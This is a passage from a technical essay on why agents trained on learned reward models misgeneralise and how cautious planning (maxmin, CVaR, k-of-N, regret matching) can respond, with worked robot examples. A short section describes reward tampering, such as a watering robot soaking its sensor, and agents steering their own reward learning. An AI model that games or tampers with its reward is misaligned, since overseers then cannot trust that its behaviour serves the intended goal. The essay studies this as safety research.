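Large differences between the options also reduce the average disappointment. When three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. The average disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.85 when all three are equally good. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, and replaces the 0.22 that a faulty simulation produced for their original article.

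Disappointment alone does not show that the agent chose badly. If the options are alike apart from their estimates, and the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. Choosing the highest estimate becomes less reliable when some estimates are much noisier than others, as in the example with the safe option. An agent choosing between familiar and novel actions is usually in this position. The estimates for novel actions have the largest errors, so they are more likely to be the highest, and an agent that ignores the difference in noise tends to choose the actions it knows least about.

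Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy: combine each estimate with a prior and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. This removes the average disappointment if the prior is right. Suppose the agent knew that the true values of novel options are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With errors of standard deviation 1, it should multiply each novel estimate by 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. An estimate of 1.54 shrinks to about 0.31, so the agent keeps the safe option. It would switch to a novel option only if the estimate were above 4.2.

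This agent is still greedy, since it plans on the mean of its belief with no aversion to risk. The optimizer's curse is therefore an argument against trusting raw estimates, not against maximising itself. But to apply the remedy, the agent needs to know how large the errors are and how good novel options usually turn out to be. Ben-Haim asks where those probability distributions would come from, and there may be no good answer for a situation that the reward data do not represent.

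### Why low training error does not guarantee low regret

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data it was not fitted to, drawn from the same source as the training data. Regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best available policy, depends on different errors. Write d* for the best policy's discounted counts of states and actions, and d̂ for the greedy policy's. Because the greedy policy scores at least as well as the best policy under r̂,

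regret ≤ Σ d*(s, a) [r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)] + Σ d̂(s, a) [r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)]

The first sum measures how far the model underrates what the best policy would do, and the second measures how far it overrates what the greedy policy does. The average error on the data instead weights each mistake by how often that state and action appear in the data.

Suppose one state-action pair accounts for one in 10,000 examples, and the model overestimates its reward by 10. This adds 10²/10,000 = 0.01 to the mean squared error, which is easy to overlook. If the agent can repeat the action at every step and γ is 0.9, the pair has a total weight of ten in the second sum, and the error can reduce the agent's discounted return by up to 100.

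How tightly a low mean squared error limits individual errors depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent what a policy would visit. If every pair makes up at least a share c of the data and the mean squared error is ε, no single error can exceed √(ε/c). With c at one in 10,000, guaranteeing that every error is below 0.1 requires a mean squared error below one millionth. If the data leave out a pair, c is zero and the formula gives no limit on that pair's error.

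Fluri, Lang and colleagues call the gap between the two measures an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high. How low the error must be therefore depends on the data, so a designer cannot tell from the error alone whether regret will be low.

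*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with unlimited, noise-free data. The dose of a treatment runs from 0 to 1. Its benefit rises linearly to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A designer fits a straight line through the origin to data spread evenly over all doses, and gets a predicted benefit of 99.5 times the dose. The mean squared error is about 33, so a typical error is less than 6 points on a scale of 100. The designer then recommends a dose of 1 because it has the highest predicted benefit, 99.5, but its true benefit is 0. Moving the true peak closer to 1 makes the mean squared error arbitrarily small without changing the true benefit of the recommended dose.

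Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop might be unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has only one input, and they argue that such errors can occur in far more places when a model has many inputs. In a second demonstration, closer to real use, they simulated assigning refugees to cities in a world designed so that no assignment could raise employment above what a random one would achieve. A standard method, which uses a predictive model to choose a policy and then a model of the same kind to evaluate it, estimated gains of about 60%.

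A designer therefore can't use the reward model to check how well a greedy policy will do. A second reward model fitted to separate data corrects for chance errors in the first sample, but not for errors that both models share. In the dose example, every straight line fitted to fresh data would peak at the same useless dose.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the mismatch in simulated robots. The researchers fitted reward models to more than 52,000 pairwise comparisons of robot movements, so that the preferred movement in each pair would score higher. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one. The table shows how often the model ranked unseen pairs correctly and how often each policy succeeded.

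| Task | Pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the policy trained on it a higher score than the successful policy, so poor training of the policies does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward and the successful policy scored 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129. Training had led the first policy to behaviour that the reward model rated very highly and that the comparisons had hardly covered.

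In most of the movements recorded for the feeding robot, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving further in that direction usually brought it closer. The model learned to reward the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth. That difference keeps improving after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot was rewarded for moving the spoon behind the person's head. The signed difference and the true distance were nearly interchangeable on the recorded data, and the mismatch became apparent only when a policy maximised the score.

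Tien and colleagues also tried removing inputs that don't affect the true reward. In the reaching task, these were the angles and speeds of the arm's joints. With the full set of inputs, the robot had learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing the joint inputs improved the policy drastically. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to policy quality throughout, and in some experiments it went up while the resulting policy got worse.

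A reward model can also fail when it is reused to train a new agent, even if it passed a test with the first one. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that earlier work mostly measured the performance of agents trained alongside the reward model. They used the finished models to train new policies from random starting points, and found failures that the usual test misses. A plausible reason is that the first agent's behaviour shapes the reward model's training data, so the model has less data about the situations a new agent reaches when it explores elsewhere.

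### Failures that look similar

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal because its designers misspecified the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how this happens. The true measure of a task is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which gives a learning agent little feedback, so experts replace it with more frequent rewards that they adjust by trial and error. If these rewards misrepresent the task, a reward model that reproduces them perfectly will still mislead the agent, and more data of any kind will only reinforce the mistake. In the cactus experiment, by contrast, the designers had specified the right penalty but the robot had never seen it, so data from a few monitored cacti could have corrected the model.

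Amin and colleagues call it reward misspecification when a robot learns "avoid laptops" from demonstrations about coffee, because the learned reward misses what people intended. They reserve "misgeneralisation" for arbitrary outputs on unfamiliar objects. Here, both cases count as reward misgeneralisation if the learned reward is right in the demonstrated situations and wrong elsewhere, because the fault lies in how the model extends the data rather than in the data.

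Tampering is different again, because the agent changes the process that produces its rewards. A watering robot would be tampering if it poured water on a moisture sensor and left the plant dry. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse a related problem in agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent may steer its learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, or refuse to learn at all. They call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent cannot steer it in this way. An agent with a fixed reward model has no ongoing learning process to steer. The robot that watered cacti followed a wrong prediction without interfering with anything.

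Goal misgeneralisation is the most closely related problem, and its standard example is the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to cross a level full of enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents could still dodge enemies and jump over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

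The ambiguity is the same as in the cactus experiment, since "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards in every training level. But the CoinRun agents had no explicit reward model, and the rewards they trained on were correct. Their training algorithm adjusted the policy directly, and the policy generalised wrongly by coming to depend on direction. A planner that knew the level and had a correct reward function for coins would have gone to the coin wherever it was. Tien and colleagues make the same distinction between their own results, where the reward models were wrong, and CoinRun, which shows that a policy can fail even if the reward is perfect.

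This distinction is harder to make when a designer fits a reward model to levels like these, because the model may attribute the reward to the coin or to the wall beside it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls mistakes of this kind in reward learning "reward confusion". A single agent can contain more than one version of the error. Langosco and colleagues studied agents with one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward, and found that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

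Their other experiments show that inductive bias can determine how an agent generalises, and that a little data can be enough to overcome it. Agents trained to find a yellow line in a maze were given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The training rewards fitted a preference for either colour or shape, yet the agents went for the gem 89% of the time. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Going right and getting the coin led to different rewards only in those levels, so adding more ordinary levels could not have provided the same information.

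This distinction affects which remedy will work. An ensemble of reward models can show that the value of a coin or a cactus is uncertain, and a planner can take that uncertainty into account. But an ensemble does not protect an agent whose policy has already learned to run right and does not use a reward model when it acts.

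## What caution means and whether it is rational

When the delivery robot knows that its five reward models disagree about the black floor, it still needs a rule for choosing which way to go. A cautious robot gives up some expected reward to avoid an option that could turn out badly.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues define caution as risk aversion under the epistemic uncertainty that remains after an agent has repeatedly interacted with its environment. They start from the observation that people in unfamiliar settings ask for oversight if they can get it, prefer the more certain of two similarly promising options, and prefer situations where mistakes do less harm. For an agent that knows where its actions lead, caution is aversion to the risk from not knowing the reward function.

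An agent can also take the opposite attitude and value an option more because it is uncertain. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) does this with the utility function τ(exp(x/τ) − 1). With τ = 10, the robot's route A scores about 9.6 and route B 4.9, so A's lead grows from 1 to almost 5. This attitude suits an agent that will learn from crossing the floor, but the deployed robot will not learn from it.

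### Chance, constraints, novelty and inaction

Suppose thousands of trips have shown that a route is worth 10 on 90% of trips and −9 on the other 10%, when a door jams. The robot doesn't know what will happen today, but it knows the odds, so its uncertainty is aleatoric. The route is worth 8.1 on average. A robot that is averse only to not knowing the reward function prefers the route to a guaranteed 4, while a robot averse to chance outcomes might take the 4.

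In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) give each attitude its own setting. The first, τ, is the fraction of outcomes, starting from the worst, that the decision rule considers. The second, α, sets how well a probability distribution must explain the data, relative to the best-fitting one, to remain under consideration. The rule then uses the worst distribution that remains. It is neutral about chance but averse to unknown probabilities when τ is 1 and α is below 1. With α at 1 and τ below 1, it guards against bad luck but relies on the best-fitting estimate of the odds. They argue that an agent needs both kinds of protection, because a risk-averse plan based on the wrong odds may fail in the situations the agent knows least about.

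Caution also differs from obeying preset constraints. A rule such as "never cross a wet floor" works if the designers foresaw the danger and the robot can recognise it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues object that designers cannot list every hazard in an open-ended setting. Caution needs no such list, but it doesn't guarantee safety, since a cautious robot will do something terrible if all its reward models assign it high reward.

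Caution differs from novelty detection because it responds to disagreement about rewards rather than to unfamiliarity. If the five models had predicted 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 for route A, the black floor would be just as unfamiliar, but a cautious robot would cross it because even the lowest prediction would beat route B's 4.

A cautious robot will still act if acting is better than waiting under every reward model. Here, route B is worth 4 and waiting is worth 0 under all of them. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability distribution in the agent's set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. If we treat each reward model as one such distribution, B beats waiting on both tests. Whether A or B is better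 depends on the model, so neither is objectively better, but a cautious robot chooses B because its minimum is higher, 4 against −9.

### The argument for caution

The argument for going round has four premises:

- Several reward functions fit the data.
- Some of them make the greedy choice disastrous.
- The agent can tell where they disagree.
- A tolerable option exists.

The examples of the coffee robot's vase and the watering robot's cacti leave little doubt that several reward functions can fit the same data. But caution also requires the agent to consider the true reward function, or one close to it. Without the fifth model, the delivery robot's worst prediction for route A would be 7, and the robot would cross wet resin even if it followed the most cautious rule.

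Whether an agent foresees a disaster can depend on whether it has met something similar. In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' driving simulation, the car received a penalty of twice its speed for hitting an obstacle beside the road in training. Some networks in the ensemble extended this penalty to obstacles on the road, and the researchers attribute the cautious policies' slower driving to those networks. If the car had never hit anything, perhaps no network would have predicted a penalty. The case for caution also depends on the size of the possible loss. If the fifth model predicted 3 for route A, the robot would risk losing 1 for a possible gain of up to 6, and would have little reason to go round.

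The agent can act on disagreement only if its models disagree about the risky options and agree about the safe one. An earlier version of Mohammedalamen and colleagues' paper explains that if one action earned the same reward throughout training, every network learns that reward, and uncertainty about the other actions then pushes a cautious policy towards the action with the constant reward.

The researchers used the first digit task with noisy rewards to test how much training data an agent needs before risk aversion makes it ask for help more often on novel images. With 600 training images, risk aversion had no such effect. The researchers infer that the networks had not yet learned that asking for help gives a small, steady reward. With 6,000 images, more risk-averse policies did ask for help more often, and the effect was even stronger than with all 60,000.

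Agreement can also mislead. If the networks' predictions all drift towards the same constant on unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues' results suggest they might, the ensemble will agree where it knows least. Löhr and colleagues avoid relying on agreement by measuring how much evidence lies near the new case. Each training example counts for between 0 and 1, depending on its similarity, and the total is e. Suppose none of the nearby examples ended in harm. Their rule then keeps any probability of harm h for which

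(1 − h)ᵉ ≥ α

With α at 0.1, harm probabilities of up to about 2% remain plausible if e is 100, up to 21% if e is 10, and up to 90% if e is 1. The agent is less sure when it has less evidence, however confident the network's prediction is. But the similarities come from the network's internal features, so if it represents a cactus much as it represents a plant, the evidence about plants will also count for the cactus.

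The delivery robot can take route B, which is tolerable, and could wait if that route were closed. Some agents have no option they know to be safe, so caution can only limit the damage.

### Whether expected value already counts the bad cases

Even if all four premises hold, it doesn't follow that the robot should go round. Its average prediction is 5 for route A and 4 for route B. The average for route A already includes the fifth model's prediction of −9, without which it would be 8.5. A risk-neutral Bayesian would therefore say that a planner that gives the fifth model extra weight counts it twice.

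In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg has an exasperated follower of Leonard Savage raise this objection. Savage's axioms imply that a rational person acts on definite probabilities. Ellsberg imagines the reply that the best guess rests on very little: "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies".

This describes the robot's position well. Its ensemble has only an implicit prior, which depends on how the designers initialise and train the networks. A small ensemble can also miss unlikely dangers. If a sound belief gave a 10% probability to reward functions that heavily penalise black floors, five independent draws from it would all miss these functions 59% of the time. If one of the five draws were such a function, the danger would get a weight of 20%, twice the probability it should have. Real networks also share a design and a dataset, so they may all miss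 the same danger.

The robot's choice is sensitive to errors of this size. If the fifth model has probability p and the other four share the rest equally, the expected return of route A is

8.5 − 17.5p

This exceeds 4 if p is below about 26%. The ensemble's estimate of p is 20%, but the robot has no data that would distinguish 20% from 30%.

### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Ellsberg argued that people treat known and unknown odds differently, and may still do so after reflection. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins under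 either of the last two bets.

The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which an event that pays the same under two options should not affect the choice between them. Drawing a yellow ball pays nothing under either of the first two bets and $100 under either of the last two, so that outcome should not affect either choice. Ellsberg found that a number of people, including Savage, kept to their choices after thinking this through. Ellsberg relied on informal questioning and declined to judge whether the choices were optimal. His evidence shows that people can keep the attitude after reflection, but not that it is rational.

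He also proposed a rule for acting on it. An option's score is

ρ × (its expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (its lowest reasonable expected value)

where ρ (rho) is the person's confidence in the estimate. If the robot thinks it reasonable that the fifth model is simply right, route A scores 5ρ − 9(1 − ρ) and route B scores 4. The robot crosses the black floor only if ρ is above 13/14, or about 93%. As its confidence grows, the rule approaches ordinary expected value. Ellsberg's defence of the extra weight on bad cases is practical: it favours actions whose value depends little on which estimate is right, without giving up much on the best guess. Going round costs the robot 1 unit of estimated return and spares it a range of predictions 19 units wide.

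The rule also tends to favour existing practice, because people usually know its odds better than those of an innovation. Ellsberg noted that some people might count this in the rule's favour and others against it.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), the working paper behind their 1989 article, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave such preferences a formal foundation. Their decision maker holds a set of probability distributions and values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. They prove that a person's preferences take this form exactly when those preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Under the most distinctive axiom, which concerns hedging, a mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to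 bet on removes the uncertainty about the odds, because the chance of winning is then exactly 50% whatever the proportion.

The robot can value options this way without treating the worst model as certain. If its set includes every p from 10% to 40%, the lowest expected return of route A is 1.5 and the robot goes round, but if the set stops at 25%, the lowest is about 4.1 and the robot crosses. The theorem shows that this attitude is consistent with plausible axioms, but does not determine how wide the robot's set should be.

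Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that these preferences look much less reasonable once decisions unfold over time. For example, a person facing Ellsberg's 90-ball urn might first be offered insurance that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow and, if it is not, bet on red or black. By that point the insurance is worthless and its price is a sunk cost, so having bought it should not affect the bet. But a person who plans ahead with Ellsberg's preferences, and sticks to the plan, will bet on red if they did not buy the insurance and on black if they did. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that such people may prefer not to receive information.

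Problems with new information matter less to a deployed agent that receives no further evidence about its rewards. But the agent can still face something like the sunk-cost problem if it judges its whole trip by the worst case. Suppose one model values the trip so far at 0 and another values it at 10. For the last step, option X is worth 5 under both models, while Y is worth 6 under the first and 0 under the second. X has the better worst case for the last step alone, 5 against 0. But Y has the better worst case for the whole trip, 6 against 5, so rewards that the agent can no longer affect change its choice.

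Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the aversion to unknown odds in Ellsberg's results as a habit that people carry over from situations in which an opponent can rig the odds, where they consider it rational. That reason for caution applies when someone writes jailbreaks for a language model, but not when an agent encounters an unfamiliar black floor.

### Correcting the belief or the reward scale

A Bayesian can accept that ensembles are unreliable and still reject extra aversion. The designers should raise the probability of disaster if the ensemble underestimates it, and lower the reward for ruining the robot if −9 is too mild. Either correction could make a robot that plans using the ensemble's mean take route B.

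*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives an example in which this approach makes an agent behave conservatively with no added aversion to uncertainty. The agent has a budget of 1,000 to divide among 1,005 quantities, with diminishing returns on each. People care about five known quantities and 100 of the others, but the agent doesn't know which 100. If its goal is the average of the five known quantities, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. The essay then redefines the goal as the lowest of the 105 quantities that matter, on the grounds that losing one thing people care about can spoil everything else. An agent that maximises the expected value of this goal spreads its budget widely. It still neglects quantities that are 40 times as expensive to raise if there are only a few of them, but if there are 40, the chance that none matters is only about 1.4%, so it has to raise them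 too.

The example works only if someone has listed the thousand quantities and knows that more of each is never bad. The essay acknowledges that both conditions could be hard to meet, and in a novel situation the designers lack both the list and that knowledge.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* doubts that an agent can safely maximise expected reward by assigning probabilities to candidate reward functions. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. The essay argues that the average of several imperfect reward functions is another imperfect reward function, and that an agent maximising it may sacrifice the true function even when that function has a high probability. Suppose the true function has a probability of 40%, and a plan scores −10 under it and +10 under all the others. The plan's expected score is 2, so an agent that could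 otherwise get 0 would carry it out. The essay grants that candidates fitted to the same data will often agree, which makes such a complete sacrifice less likely.

Replying to their critics in *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) accept that Bayesian methods do not establish what makes a belief reasonable. This limits the double-counting objection, which succeeds against an agent with a well-founded belief and a reward scale that reflects the stakes. The delivery robot has neither. Raising the fifth model's probability from 20% to 30% would be as much of a guess as deciding to be cautious, and would lead to the same route. Caution is easier to defend as a response to a doubtful belief than as a permanent preference, and it should weaken as the belief improves.

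### The zero-point problem

Caution based on the worst case has a technical weakness that planning on the mean does not, which is that adding a constant to every score in one model can change the choice. If the designers add 14 to every score in the fifth model, for example, it still ranks B first, C second and A last, by the same margins.

| Option | Lowest score, models 1–4 | Model 5 | Model 5 plus 14 | Worst score before | Worst score after |
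|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short route | 7 | −9 | 5 | −9 | 5 |
| B: long route | 4 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| C: wait | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The option with the best worst score changes from B to A, although each model still ranks the options in the same order as before. The mean score of every option rises by 2.8, so a robot that plans on the mean makes the same choice as before.

How much this matters depends on what data the reward models are fitted to. Models fitted to numerical rewards can be shifted only slightly, because their predictions must match the recorded rewards. Adding 14 to the fifth model's predictions, for example, would make it badly wrong about carpeted corridors. Models fitted to comparisons, such as those of Tien and colleagues, can be shifted by any amount, because adding a constant to every score leaves all the comparisons the same.

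One remedy is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is how far a route falls short of the best available score under a given model. The best available scores under the original five models are 10, 9, 8, 7 and 4. Route B's largest regret is 6, under the first model, and route A's is 13, under the fifth. Adding 14 to every score under the fifth model also raises its best score by 14, so the regrets stay the same and the robot chooses B with or without the change.

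Regret has weaknesses of its own. Dividing the fifth model's original scores by 10 also preserves its ranking, but it reduces A's largest regret to 1.3, so the robot crosses the floor. The choice can also depend on a route the robot rejects. If a route D becomes available, worth 20 under the first model and −9 under the others, the largest regrets become 13 for A, 16 for B, 20 for C and 18 for D, and the robot switches from B to A. Ellsberg points out that decisions based on regret obey the sure-thing principle but violate another of Savage's axioms, which requires a consistent ordering of the options.

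### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered the zero-point problem in *Inverse Reward Design* while planning with uncertain rewards. They propose that a robot treat its hand-written reward function, the "proxy" reward, as evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, a designer called Alice expects the robot to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt paths and reaching a target quickly. She does not think of lava, so the robot may drive straight through it if it takes her function literally.

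The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If w̃ stands for the proxy and w* for the true reward function, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward, in training, of the behaviour w̃ produces)

A larger β represents a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this model of the designer into a belief about w*. Both reward functions are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Training contains no lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the reward. The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass from Alice's proxy, but stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

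Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious planning in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. In the simplest version, each terrain had its own feature. In another, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed on lava, which one identified as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, and no feature marked lava. Robots that combined the inferred belief with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. Both did worse when the proxy relied on a terrain classifier, which was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

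The only new terrain in the test was harmful, so a robot could do well by avoiding anything new. The test cannot show how much a robot loses by avoiding new things that are good. The researchers acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold", and suggest that it use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

To plan, the robot samples reward functions from its belief and looks for the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. The researchers found it more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step than over the whole path. They suggest that different reward functions in the sample can then penalise different kinds of terrain, so no single function has to penalise them all. Taking the worst case at each step also stops past rewards from affecting later choices.

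Measuring every reward relative to a reference handles the zero-point problem, but the choice of reference can decide the outcome. In the delivery robot example, route A scores 6, 5, 4, 3 and −13 relative to B, so B has the better worst case. Route B scores −6, −5, −4, −3 and 13 relative to A, so now A has the better worst case. The reference option wins unless another option beats it under every model.

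Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references. Using the starting state makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. Using the average features of its behaviour in training makes it fall back on similar behaviour. The third reference adjusts for how much reward is available across all possible paths. The training average worked best in a preliminary comparison. They attribute this to the test maps, which usually contained a path much like those in training, and they expect the best reference to vary with the situation.

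## Computing a cautious policy

The delivery robot has only three options, so it can list and compare their scores. An agent that acts over many steps can't do this, because even ten states and five actions give 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, ways to assign an action to every state. A greedy planner doesn't have to list them all because it optimizes one fixed reward function. A cautious planner has no such function, because the reward model that is worst for one policy may be best for another.

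Mohammedalamen and colleagues get around this by improving a policy in small steps. At each step, they find the reward models under which the current policy does worst and adjust the policy to do better under those.

### The ensemble as a belief

The method starts with the ensemble of networks that represents the agent's belief. Each network has its own random initial parameters and trains on the familiar examples in a different order.

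Mohammedalamen and Bowling checked whether such networks disagree more about situations their data doesn't cover. They used a later version of their plant-watering world, in which the data covered cacti as well as plants. The 500 networks' predictions of the reward for watering were close together for both, but more spread out for plants that were not in the data.

Agreement about a safe action can come from the training procedure. In the first digit task, asking for help always earned 0.25. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that if training favours small weights, as it commonly does, the weights for this action's output shrink towards zero, leaving only a fixed term. The prediction then does not depend on the image, so it is about 0.25 for both a shoe and a digit.

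### Conditional value at risk

For a chosen fraction η (eta), conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst η of cases. It covers the range between a worst-case rule, which uses only the lowest return, and an ordinary average, which weights every return equally.

If the robot's five models have equal weight, the worst 40% of cases for route A are the scores −9 and 7, so its CVaR at 40% is their average, −1. When η covers only part of a model's weight, only that part counts. For η above 0.8, route A's CVaR is 10 − 5/η, which equals route B's 4 when η is 5/6. The robot therefore goes round by route B if η is below about 83%, where η is the worst share of its belief that it considers.

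The measure comes from finance, where the cases are usually losses and high numbers are bad. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) gives the usual definition for a loss Z:

CVaR_α[Z] = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u[Z] du, with u running from α to 1

VaR_u, the value at risk, is the u-quantile of the loss, so the loss stays at or below it with probability u. In this notation, α = 0.8 selects the worst fifth of cases.

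Value at risk is simpler but ignores how bad the worst cases are. The 25th percentile of route A's scores is 7 whether the fifth model predicts −9 or −900, so a robot that maximised this percentile would cross the black floor. Value at risk is also harder to optimise. Maximising a percentile is NP-hard when the uncertainty can take any form, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

CVaR can guard against chance or against lack of knowledge, depending on which returns it is computed over. To guard against lack of knowledge, the agent must compute it over the policy's average return in each environment drawn from the agent's belief. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this average from the return of a single run.

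Löhr and colleagues show that a CVaR objective can leave an agent unsafe when the cases reflect only chance. They gave one agent this objective but only a single best estimate of how dangerous a hazard was. The agent was unsafe exactly when its data contained few observations of the hazard.

### Drawing N models and keeping the k worst

*Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) introduced the k-of-N measure. It scores a policy by drawing N models from the belief and averaging the policy's expected return over the k models where that return is lowest. The table shows this calculation for the delivery robot, using the five models as a single draw with N = 5.

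| k | Average of A's k worst scores | Average of B's k worst scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 4 | B |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | B |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4 | B |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | A |

The full method draws N new models each time, so a danger that few models predict will be in some draws and missing from others. This blurs the cut-off between the cases that count and those that don't. Chen and Bowling prove that the weight on percentile η of the belief is proportional to

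1 − I_η(k, N − k)

where I is a standard function, the regularised incomplete beta function. The expression is the probability that fewer than k of the other N − 1 draws are worse than a model at percentile η. When k equals N, every percentile has the same weight and the measure is the plain average. When k is 1, the weight is proportional to (1 − η)^(N−1), which concentrates on the very worst models as N grows. If k and N grow together, the weight approaches a step that ends at k/N, which is CVaR at that fraction.

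The approximation is loose for small N. CVaR at 20% puts all its weight on the worst fifth of the belief, while by this formula 10-of-50 puts about 89% there and 1-of-5 about 67%.

These measures are easier to optimise than a single percentile because they never give a better percentile more weight than a worse one. Chen and Bowling prove that, given some smoothness, this condition is enough for an efficient approximation when only rewards are uncertain. Optimising a single percentile violates the condition because it gives weight to that percentile but none to the worse ones.

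The k-of-N measure ranks the models by how well the whole policy does under each, and this can favour random choices. Suppose the robot must cross a black or a white floor, or take a carpeted detour that both models value at 4. One model values the black floor at 10 and the white at 0, and the other reverses these values. Each floor scores 0 under one of the models, so a planner that judges each option by its lower score prefers the detour to either floor. But choosing between the floors with a fair coin has an expected return of 5 under both models, so the planner prefers the coin toss to the detour. Some designers may not find this reassuring, since whichever model is right, the robot still has an even chance of crossing the floor worth 0.

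### Improving the policy by regret matching

Chen and Bowling treat the search for the best policy as a game. One player chooses a policy without knowing which N models chance has drawn, and an opponent then picks the k of those models that are worst for that policy. A policy that does as well as possible against this opponent is optimal under the k-of-N measure. Chen and Bowling solve the game with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method for large games with hidden information, such as poker.

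In this method, an action's regret is the amount by which it would have done better than the current policy. Mohammedalamen and colleagues start with a policy that gives every action the same probability, and repeat these steps:

1. Draw N reward models from the ensemble.
2. Compute the current policy's expected return under each, and keep the k models with the lowest.
3. Average those k reward functions into one, r̄.
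4. For each state s and action a, compute the regret q(s, a) − v(s). Here q(s, a) is the return under r̄ from taking a and then following the current policy, and v(s) is the return from following the current policy throughout.
5. Add each regret to a running total for that state and action.
6. In each state, give every action with a positive total a probability proportional to that total, and give the others zero.

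If no total in a state is positive, any action probabilities will work, such as equal ones. Step 3 is exact because return is linear in the rewards.

For the delivery robot with k = 1, the starting policy takes each option with probability 1/3. Its expected return is positive under the first four models and (−9 + 4 + 0)/3 = −5/3 under the fifth, so the fifth is the worst. Under that model, the regret for route A is −9 + 5/3 = −22/3. The table shows two rounds of the calculation.

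| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Regret in round 1 | −22/3 | 17/3 | 5/3 |
| New probability | 0 | 17/22 | 5/22 |
| Regret in round 2 | −133/11 | 10/11 | −34/11 |
| Total regret | −19.4 | 6.6 | −1.4 |
| New probability | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the first round, the robot no longer takes route A, and its expected return is 34/11, or about 3.1, under every model. The models therefore tie for worst in round two, and the table uses the fifth model again. With the first model instead, A's total would be about −0.4, and the robot would still always take route B.

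Later ties could return route A to the policy for a while, but as soon as the policy gives A any probability, the fifth model is again the worst and A's total falls. With k = 5, the same procedure puts all the probability on A after three rounds.

The table adds up ordinary regrets, as the theory requires. The pseudocode that Mohammedalamen and colleagues published replaces each negative regret with zero before adding it, so a total can never fall. In this example, the total for waiting would stay at 5/3 after round one. The probability of waiting would shrink only as B's total grew, and would still be between 4% and 5% after 100 rounds.

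### The convergence theorem

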